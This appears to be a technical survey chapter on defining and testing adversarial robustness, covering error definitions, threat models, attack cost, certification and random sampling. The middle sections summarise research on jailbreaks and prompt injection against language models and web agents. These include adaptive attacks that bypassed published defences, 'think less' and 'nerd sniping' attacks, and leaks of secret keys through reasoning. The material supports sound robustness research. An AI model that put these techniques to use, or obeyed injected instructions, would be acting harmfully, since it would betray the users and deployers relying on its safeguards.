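The 3 that became a 5 is an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the attacker changes the correct answer but the classifier's answer stays the same. On the line, these failures lie between −0.2 and 0, and only the error-region definition counts them. Suggala and colleagues' definition excludes them because it does not count any change that alters the correct label.

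In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced such examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their program took a test digit and searched the training pictures for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then made the test digit as much like that picture as the limit allowed. The program made 100 examples for each type of limit, and one of the researchers also made 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

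Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. The table gives the success rates when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Largest change per pixel | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

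When the limit applied to the number of changed pixels instead, the program succeeded 55% of the time, and its successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues next tested classifiers on the altered pictures that people had given a new label. On those made with the 0.3 limit, an undefended classifier agreed with the new label 33% of the time. The digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3, never agreed with it. The number of pictures was small, but every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one, and training against larger changes reduced agreement further.

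One classifier came with a proof from its developers that at least 87% of test pictures would keep their correct original label under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 examples at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples it matched the human label 12% of the time, which is about chance for ten digits. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and for many of these pictures the label should have changed.

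A change of 0.4 is about 13 times the standard budget for colour photographs, so these numbers don't apply to RobustBench. A smaller budget would avoid many of these cases, but the classifier might fail on larger changes that don't alter the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple pasted over the bird, next to the same photograph with barely visible random noise. The two changes have the same L2 size, so any L2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

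A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is out of reach. A perfect measure would always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, so anyone who had it could correctly classify any new picture by copying the label of the nearest known example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

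Some altered inputs have no correct answer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping the classifier's original answer. At the largest setting, many pictures had become coloured noise, yet the classifier still gave every picture its original label with almost full confidence. A separately trained network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and model. Adversarial training didn't make the attack less successful.

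This classifier is perfect when measured against the original labels. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was also close to zero, because the test treated those confident answers as correct. These pictures wouldn't count as errors under Tramèr and colleagues' definition either, since it requires the altered picture to have a new, recognisable label. A specification has to define what the system should do with an unrecognisable input, such as decline to answer.

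### Choosing a definition

The corrupted-instance definition fits cases where the label is a fact about something the attacker can't change. In the mole classifier example, the reference label comes from a biopsy. Altering the photograph doesn't alter the mole, so "malignant" is an error for a harmless mole even if the new photograph would mislead a dermatologist. This definition needs only one label per original input, which an ordinary test set already has. With a large enough budget, though, the attacker can erase the evidence from the photograph, and the clinic can no longer learn much about the classifier from its failures.

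The error-region definition is better when the label describes the altered input itself. If someone rewrites a malicious program so heavily that it no longer does any harm, a detector that calls it harmless is right. If someone changes one word of a friendly message and turns it into a threat, a filter that still calls it friendly is wrong. The corrupted-instance definition would count the detector's answer as an error and the filter's answer as correct.

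Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default and treat the other two as ways to approximate it when the true rule is unavailable. Gourdeau thinks the choice should depend on the problem, because a small change is unlikely to turn an image of a boat into one of a dog, but a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

The error-region definition is hard to apply because it requires a reference label for every altered input. An attack program may try thousands of versions of each picture, too many for experts to label. For chatbots, the label often comes from another model, which makes errors of its own.

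Prediction change needs no labels, so it can be useful for checking a system on unlabelled data from daily use. It should always come with a separate measure of accuracy, because a classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction and would get a perfect score.

It takes less work to run the attack against the original labels and then ask people to relabel only the inputs that fooled the system, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. This removes false failures but can't find invariance-based ones, because the classifier's output still matches the original label and nobody relabels those inputs. Finding them takes a separate search that starts by changing the correct answer. For digits, the most effective method was to have a person alter the images in an image editor.

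Testers need a rule for when labellers disagree. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement to count a label as changed, while Bartoldson and colleagues kept the original label if even one person was confident in it. The same altered picture could keep its original label under one rule and not the other, so the definition of error should include the labelling rule.

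## What the attacker may change, know and spend

In the mole classifier example, the attacker has a copy of the model and may shift each colour value by up to 2/255. There is no limit on how long the attacker may search for a change that works. Tests of image classifiers usually limit how much the attacker may change the image. Chatbot users can type almost anything, so chatbot testers often limit the attacker's effort instead.

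### Distances between pictures

The table compares three ways to alter a picture of 32 by 32 pixels whose left half is black and right half is white. Colour values range from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Pixels changed (L0) | Largest change to one value (L∞) | Straight-line distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighten every black value and darken every white value by 8/255 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
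| Move the whole picture one pixel to the right | 32 | 1 | 9.80 |

An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the first alteration, a limit of one changed pixel allows only the second, and RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5 allows none of the three. A person might not notice the third, which moves the picture sideways by one pixel, but its L2 distance is more than five times that of either of the others. Gilmer and colleagues give this sideways move as an example of a subtle change that, for most pictures, is large by any of these measures.

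A test at a single limit also gives no information about changes just beyond it. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a curve showing the attack's success rate at a range of limits. The rate should reach 100% as the limit grows, and if it levels off earlier, the attack program may be faulty. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) estimates such a curve by dividing a fixed number of queries among several attacks.

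### A distance fitted to the task

Muthukumar and colleagues replace the distance with a threat function, which scores each change by how close it comes to altering the correct label. The score depends on the original picture and on the direction of the change as well as its size.

Their method, Projected Displacement, starts with unsafe directions, in which a large enough change would give the picture a different correct label. For a picture $x$ and a change $\delta$, the threat is

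$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

The variable $u$ ranges over the unsafe directions, $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change $\delta$ moves the picture $x$ in direction $u$, and $g(x,u)$ is how far $x$ can move in that direction before its correct label changes. If the label changes after 10 units and $\delta$ moves the picture 3 units in that direction, the threat from that direction is 0.3. The formula takes the highest value over all unsafe directions.

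If the values of $g$ were exact, any change that altered the correct label would have a threat above 1. A test that allowed every change with a threat of at most 1 would therefore never penalise the true rule, whereas a test that uses an ordinary distance can.

Nobody knows the exact values for real photographs, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate them. They choose 50 representative training pictures from each other class, treat the direction towards each picture as unsafe, and assume the label changes halfway there.

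They tested Projected Displacement on ImageNet with 150 corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog at five strengths, each applied to 5,000 pictures. They compared the average threat of these corruptions with that of replacing a picture with one from another class. Any L∞ limit that excluded the replacements also excluded several harmless corruptions. Projected Displacement could exclude the replacements and still allow most of the corruptions. So could DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity, but attackers can fool networks of this kind too. None of these changes came from an attacker looking for a picture with a new label and a low threat score, so the test doesn't show how Projected Displacement would hold up against one.

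Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored six RobustBench classifiers with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Adding their own limit raised the best classifier's robust accuracy from 25% to 32%. XCiT-L12 rose from 4% to 17% and moved from last place to fifth. Some increase was inevitable because the attacker had fewer changes to choose from. They ran AutoAttack under the L∞ limit alone and then moved its results inside the added limit, so an attack designed for both limits might well have produced lower scores.

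### Starting from what the attacker needs

Gilmer and colleagues define the allowed inputs by what the attacker is trying to achieve. They distinguish five classes, based on whether the attacker has to start from a particular input and what the result must still contain or look like.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Who fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that a person can't detect the change | No real case found |
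| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | People who illegally stream boxing matches |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a genuine input | Only scenarios, such as banned visitors who disguise themselves to get past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spammers and malware authors |
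| Unconstrained input | Anything | Hackers who reported breaking the iPhone X's face recognition |

Distance from an original input can be the wrong way to limit what an attacker may change. A spammer, for example, may design an image from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter, so there is no original from which to measure a change.

It also matters whether the people who see the input side with the attacker, like viewers of a pirated boxing match, or oppose the attacker, like guards at an entrance.

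A physical attacker, such as someone who wears a disguise or puts stickers on a road sign, can't set individual pixel values. The change has to work in different light and from different angles, though it can be large. In the mole example, someone with access to the image file could shift every colour value, while a patient could only change the skin or the way the photograph is taken, so the threat models for these two attackers need different sets of allowed changes.

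Broader sets of allowed changes are more realistic but harder to test. A program can easily check whether every pixel stayed within 2/255 of its original value, but a person may have to judge whether an altered email still delivers its advertisement.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, points out that text has no natural equivalent of a pixel distance. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) instead limits the share of a document that the attacker may write. It examines automated judges that read a computer's response and decide whether to confirm the result of a security test. It expresses the judge's failure rate as a curve over the attacker's share and defines the breakpoint as the share at which the rate has made half of its total rise. This kind of budget suits a system that reads web pages or emails, where an attacker may control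 one comment or message but not the rest.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full (white-box) access has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a score for every possible answer or just the answer. The system's owner may also limit the number of queries.

Threat models also commonly include attackers with partial knowledge. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers use pop-ups and web pages to misdirect AI systems that browse the web. The paper's stronger attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and has up to ten rounds of queries.

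Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning because they think it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret. The defender can still keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from queries. Fresh random numbers for each input can meet these conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output can't, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

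Hiding a model's weights offers only limited protection, because an attack developed on one model may work on another. In *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, an open language model, complied with 15% of harmful requests when attacked with text optimised on a different model.

Assuming the attacker has full access can still be too pessimistic for a particular product. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban someone after one prohibited upload, leaving little chance to experiment. A system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box attacker allowed the same changes. Strict query limits might make a system safe enough even if it fails the white-box test, but its developer would need separate evidence for that.

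### Why attacks have to adapt

Testing a defence requires adaptive attacks, which target that particular defence, because an attacker can often study a finished product and change methods until one works. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any fixed attack method produces inputs with some statistical pattern. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect those inputs and train a system to handle them. A test that uses only old attacks therefore gives the defender an advantage that may disappear once the product is in use.

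*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers studying image classifiers defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, then seven of nine defences from a major 2018 conference, and later all 13 defences in another review. Carlini and colleagues concluded that tests with non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility".

Defences for language models have done no better. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a chatbot to produce prohibited content, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker places instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against prompt injection and bypassed each more than half the time.

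Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Their attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In a contest they held with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

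These results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of robustness, but they don't rank the 12 defences, because the tests and attacks differed. A defence that survives an adaptive attack may still fail against a better one, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard and how competently people tried to break the defence. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release their code and trained models partly for this reason. The team that re-examined the 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

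### Putting a price on an attack

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences worked, rather than how much effort it took to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure that effort. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second model takes ten times as many attempts to break.

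Counting attempts can also mislead, because one step of an attack may take far more computation than one step of another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count arithmetic operations and plot the attack's success rate against them. They summarise the curve by the computation needed to reach 50% success:

$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda)\;:\;\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of steps the attacker may take, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of attacks that have succeeded by then, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average number of operations used. If the attack never reaches a 50% success rate within the budget, the computation required counts as infinite.

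Against Qwen2.5-7B, a gradient attack that tested 128 candidate wordings per step needed about 400 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate. An attack that put harmful requests into ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. Within ten steps, the template attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the gradient attack.

The gradient attack needed 20 trillion operations for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, a twentieth as many as for the larger model. Most of that difference may come from the computation needed to run the larger model, not from greater robustness. The larger model has 14 times as many weights, so each query takes roughly 14 times as much computation.

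The best unit for an attack budget depends on what limits the attacker. Someone who runs an open model pays for computation, while someone who attacks a company's chatbot may run out of accounts or time first. AdversariaLLM records queries, elapsed time and operations, and separates the effort of finding a harmful prompt from that of collecting answers to it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small number of attempts to predict how many an attacker would need to reach a chosen success rate.

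### When the defender spends more too

The defender can also use inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in writing before they answer.

In one group of tests, Zaremba and colleagues told the model to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text and tried to make the model give a particular answer, such as "42". The researchers varied how much the model reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, measured by the length of the text or the number of attempts. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate. For a given level of effort, more reasoning usually pushed the success rate towards zero, although in some tests the rate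 rose at first. Zaremba and colleagues think it rose because models that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's instructions properly.

They also asked 40 people to look for prompts that would make o1-preview break its content rules. The testers didn't know which of five compute levels the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, so the improvement wasn't steady. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, which makes the small differences unreliable.

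More reasoning didn't always help. When a content policy was ambiguous, attackers could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. A "think less" attack made models, especially o1-mini, cut their reasoning short. However, at every compute level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that attackers could exploit this by drawing the model into unproductive thought, which they call "nerd sniping".

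Extra reasoning also gave little protection against altered images. In OpenAI's image test, it lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. In their own experiments, extra computation helped most when a model had already had adversarial training. They argue that a model can't apply its instructions to an image it doesn't represent properly.

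The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on what the attacker can see. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, gave open models secret keys to protect and varied their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With longer reasoning, the rate at which one model kept the key out of its final answer rose from about 60% to 80%. But when the researchers also checked the reasoning, they found that longer reasoning made leaks more likely. If each token had a 0.01% chance of revealing the secret, 100 tokens would reveal it about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. A claim about effort is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the attacker can read the reasoning.

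### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have long defined security in terms of the effort an attack requires. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes the usual approach. Cryptographers define a game that the attacker wins by breaking the system, then prove that any attacker with limited computing power has only a small chance of winning. The proof shows how to turn a successful attacker into a program that solves a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the problem really is hard.

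No such proof supports the measured cost of attacking an AI system. It is the cost of the best attack tried so far, and someone could find a cheaper one at any time. Certificates do cover every permitted change, but Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates usually apply only to particular inputs, such as the pictures in a test set.

The amount of work an attacker must do also differs greatly between cryptography and machine learning. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number with little extra work for the user. In OpenAI's human test, raising compute from the lowest to the highest level doubled the attacker's work, from 11 attempts to about 23. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

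Ehghaghi and colleagues have the more modest aim of making attacks cost more than they are worth. This is reasonable when each success earns little money and needs a new search, but it works less well when attackers can reuse what they find. A prompt that costs $1,000 to discover costs ten cents per use if it works 10,000 times.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, bring the two fields closer together. They treat attacker and defender as circuits of limited size and study classification tasks that circuits of a certain size can learn. They prove that every such task has an attack of size about $S$ that fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, a defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or both. The defence may either answer correctly or flag the attacker's inputs as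 unusual.

They also construct a task in which a defender who computes after seeing the input can withstand attacks that would defeat any fixed model. This result supports the idea behind OpenAI's experiments, but it depends on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task. Neither theorem gives the resources needed to attack a particular chatbot.

### Attacks that nobody has listed

A common objection to robustness specifications is that no list of attacks can be complete. Zaremba and colleagues compare the safety of language models to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. The objection is right about specifications that only list attack methods, because a system can meet such a specification by withstanding ten named attacks and then fail against an eleventh.

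A threat model can avoid this problem by setting limits on what the attacker may do instead of listing attack methods. A limit such as "any change of up to 2/255" includes changes that no existing program would find. Testers may still miss them, but a failure found later with a new method would count against the original claim.

Some attackers will have abilities outside those limits, and a specification can state which abilities it excludes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, for example, excludes pixel-level changes and attacks that involve a compromised user or browser. A narrow scope can still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter built to handle deliberately misspelled words. It couldn't stop all spam, but it addressed a trick that spammers were using at the time.

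A developer who excludes an attack needs a reason, such as another safeguard that deals with it, and a rule for when to reconsider, because stating the exclusion doesn't protect anyone from the attack. Carlini and colleagues treat their testing checklist as a "living document" because they expect common mistakes to change. A specification could similarly require a review when someone publishes an attack that needs far fewer resources, when the model's weights leak, or when the system starts to accept a new kind of input. If the clinic began to accept mole photographs from patients' phones, it would have to reconsider who could alter them and how.

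## Worst-case and probabilistic criteria, and how each is checked

Suppose a classifier labels a mole photograph correctly, but one in every million permitted alterations makes it give the wrong answer. The mole specification counts this photograph as a failure because it allows no errors under any permitted alteration. A clinic that worries about dust and poor lighting rather than attackers might reasonably accept that error rate. Random testing cannot show that a classifier never fails, but about three million error-free random tests can support the claim that it fails less than once in a million.

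### The criteria

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, let $v(x)$ be the share of permitted alterations that cause an error:

$$v(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim S(x)}\big[f(x')\neq y\big]$$

Here $x'$ is an alteration drawn at random from the perturbation set $S(x)$, with every alteration equally likely. For the mole photograph, $v(x)$ is 0.000001.

The worst-case criterion allows no failure in the set, so it requires $v(x)=0$. Probabilistic robustness requires only $v(x)\le\rho$, where ρ (rho) is a tolerance that someone has to choose. With ρ = 0.001, the photograph passes easily. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines this criterion for any stated distribution of alterations, so a tester can give common alterations more weight than rare ones.

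Other criteria limit how bad the worst alterations are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of alterations:

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell(x')-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The loss $\ell(x')$ measures how badly the classifier does on $x'$. The best $t$ is the lowest loss in the worst share, and the second term adds the average excess over $t$ within that share.

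If the loss is one for an error and zero otherwise, CVaR is $v(x)/\rho$, up to a maximum of one. With ρ = 0.001, the worst 1,000 of every million alterations to the mole photograph include one failure, so CVaR is 0.001. With ρ = 0.000001, it is 1. Setting ρ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and shrinking it towards zero gives the worst case. CVaR is more useful when the loss has many levels, because it can distinguish a narrow mistake from a confident one. A related measure, the ρ-essential supremum, is the smallest loss that at most a share ρ of alterations exceed. It does not depend on how far they exceed it.

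All these criteria judge one input at a time. Mu and Lim propose a measure for the whole classifier in *Get Global Guarantees*, which they call tower robustness. It is the probability of a correct answer when someone draws an input at random and then draws a random alteration of it:

$$\text{tower robustness}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[1-v(x)\big]$$

The name comes from the tower law, a rule for averaging averages. The table shows what the results would be if every test picture were like the mole photograph, for which one in a million alterations is harmful.

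| Criterion | Result | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | Robust accuracy of 0% | A certificate for each picture |
| At most a share of 0.001 fail | Every picture passes | Random sampling for each picture, or a certificate |
| CVaR with ρ = 0.001 | 0.001 for every picture | Random sampling, if the loss has a known maximum |
| Tower robustness | 99.9999% | Random sampling of pictures and alterations |

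The same classifier can therefore score zero or nearly 100%, and both figures are correct.

### What attacks and certificates establish

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Mu and Lim warn that the gap between these bounds is often large and that few models improve both. They add that a ranking by the upper bound may differ from the true ranking, because a classifier trained against a particular attack may do unusually well on that attack.

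Some verification programs search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. Given enough time, such a program finds one or the other in every case, so the lower bound from proofs equals the upper bound from counterexamples.

### Interval propagation

A certificate has to cover every permitted alteration at once. Interval propagation does this by replacing each number in the classifier's calculation with a range:

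1. Replace each colour value $x$ with the range from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$.
2. Carry the ranges through each layer of weighted sums. To find the smallest possible sum, use the low end of an input's range if its weight is positive and the high end if its weight is negative. Do the opposite for the largest sum.
3. Where the network replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU, do the same to both ends of the range.
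4. At the end, calculate the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class. If every lead is positive, no permitted alteration can change the answer.

A small example shows why this method often fails to certify a safe classifier. Suppose a network has one input $a$, which the attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron calculates $2a$ and another calculates $2a-0.1$. The correct class leads by the difference between them, which is always 0.1.

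Interval propagation gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the first neuron and 0.7 to 1.1 for the second. The lower bound on the first minus the second is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, which is negative, so there is no certificate. The method doesn't account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same input and can't vary independently.

One remedy is to split the input range and check each part separately. With eight equal parts, the calculated lead is at least 0.05 in each, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to keep a formula for each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs. In this example, the two $2a$ terms then cancel and leave exactly 0.1. Leading verifiers combine both remedies. A picture has too many colour values to split them all, so for larger networks these verifiers usually split on whether a neuron's value is positive or negative.

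Developers can also train a classifier to be easier to certify. Jung and Szyller, for example, trained one to keep its calculated leads positive, gradually raising the budget from zero to 8/255 over the first half of training.

A correct verifier would never certify the mole photograph, because a harmful alteration exists. It might find that alteration, or run out of time and return no answer.

### How far certification reaches

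*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition among thirteen verification programs. For one of its benchmarks, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods for certified robustness, then gave the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column below adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

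| Pictures and L∞ budget | Network | Unaltered pictures | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |
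| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% and 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% and 32.36% |

The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be more robust. The verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wide network as for the standard one, so the ranges of their possible robust accuracy overlap.

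Obtaining these guarantees greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. At 8/255, the standard network labels 57.19% of them correctly, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader.

The competition's networks ranged from about a hundred weights to the 138 million in VGG-16, an older image classifier. The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Some VGG-16 tasks allowed only one pixel to change, and image generators with up to 68 million weights had only five inputs that could vary. Classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet had between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights, but thousands of their input values could vary.

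Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify. The competition's image transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, compared with billions in large language models, and they labelled only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

One benchmark did involve text, using a large model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and a small network with about 4,000 weights to classify the list. The verifiers checked only the small network, over a box containing the lists for paraphrases the researchers had generated. A paraphrase they hadn't generated could fall outside the box, where the proof wouldn't apply.

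In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in the program that produced it. The competition organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the verifier NeuralSAT, and one for α,β-CROWN. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so a certificate may not hold for it. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked. Part 2 of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029 already covers formal methods of this kind.

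### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's weights. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Jung and Szyller used this procedure for CIFAR-10:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the picture. The noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choose the class that the classifier returns most often.
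2. Make 10,000 new copies and count how many receive that class.
3. From the count, calculate $p$, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy receives the class. The method allows a 0.1% chance that $p$ is too high.
4. If $p$ is below one half, give no answer. Otherwise, certify the answer for every alteration within an L2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, it turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9772 into 2.

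Random noise can support a guarantee about every alteration because a small alteration barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The clouds around the original and the altered picture mostly overlap, so the share of copies that receive the winning class can't change much. In the worst possible arrangement, an alteration of L2 size $r$ reduces that share from $p$ to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

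This stays above one half, and the winning class keeps its majority, as long as $r$ is smaller than $R$.

Even if all 10,000 copies agree, $p$ is 0.9993 and the radius is only about 0.80. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on images of this size, so the certificate wouldn't cover all of them. Using more copies would increase the radius, but only slowly.

The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs to classify one picture, and not to the original. This can be an advantage. If the mole classifier also failed on about one noisy copy in a million, the other copies would almost always outvote those failures, and the smoothed version could have a certificate where the original has a known failure. With the 0.1% allowance, though, about ten in 10,000 pictures could receive a certificate based on too high a value of $p$.

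Smoothing uses random draws, but it is meant to find a distance within which no alteration succeeds. Zhao notes that it is therefore not a test of probabilistic robustness.

### How many random tests are enough?

Suppose a tester draws $n$ random alterations of the mole photograph, and the classifier gets all of them right. If the true failure share is $v$, the chance of this result is $(1-v)^n$. The tester rules out any value of $v$ that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

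$$(1-v)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-v)$ is close to $-v$ when $v$ is small, gives

$$v\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in $n$ independent draws support an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. This means that a classifier whose failure rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

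| Draws without a failure | Limit on the failure share |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | One in a million |

Mu and Lim use an exact binomial test, which gives the same rule when no draws fail and also works when some do. For example, one failure in about 4.7 million draws supports the same one-in-a-million limit. They criticise earlier work that used 100 draws per picture and treated the observed failure rate as the true rate. Even 100 draws with no failures can't show that fewer than 1% of alterations fail.

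With ρ = 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 draws, and the mole photograph has a 99.7% chance of passing. If ρ is 0.000001 instead, the photograph's failure share exactly equals the limit, so it meets the criterion but has only a 5% chance of getting through three million draws without a failure. To pass that test 95% of the time, a classifier would need a failure share of about one in 58 million. A developer who promises a limit therefore needs either a classifier whose failure share is far below it or a larger test that allows some failures.

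These numbers are for one photograph. Checking 10,000 photographs takes about 30 million runs at a limit of 0.1% and 30 billion at a limit of one in a million.

Methods for rare events can reduce the work. Zhao describes one called adaptive multi-level splitting, which draws random alterations, keeps those that bring the classifier closest to an error, generates new ones near them, and repeats the process. If a tenth of the alterations reach each new level, the estimated share that reaches the sixth is one in a million. The draws are no longer independent, so the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply and the tester needs a separate analysis of the error. Another method, PROVEN, calculates bounds on the network's output, much as a verifier does, and combines them with the known distribution of the noise.

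### What tower robustness adds

Mu and Lim object that probabilistic robustness depends on the tolerance ρ. A developer can get a better score by choosing a larger tolerance, and scores with different tolerances aren't comparable. Tower robustness doesn't use a tolerance. It also puts certificates and random tests on a common scale, because a certified picture counts as 1 in the average and a picture with at most 1% failures counts as at least 0.99.

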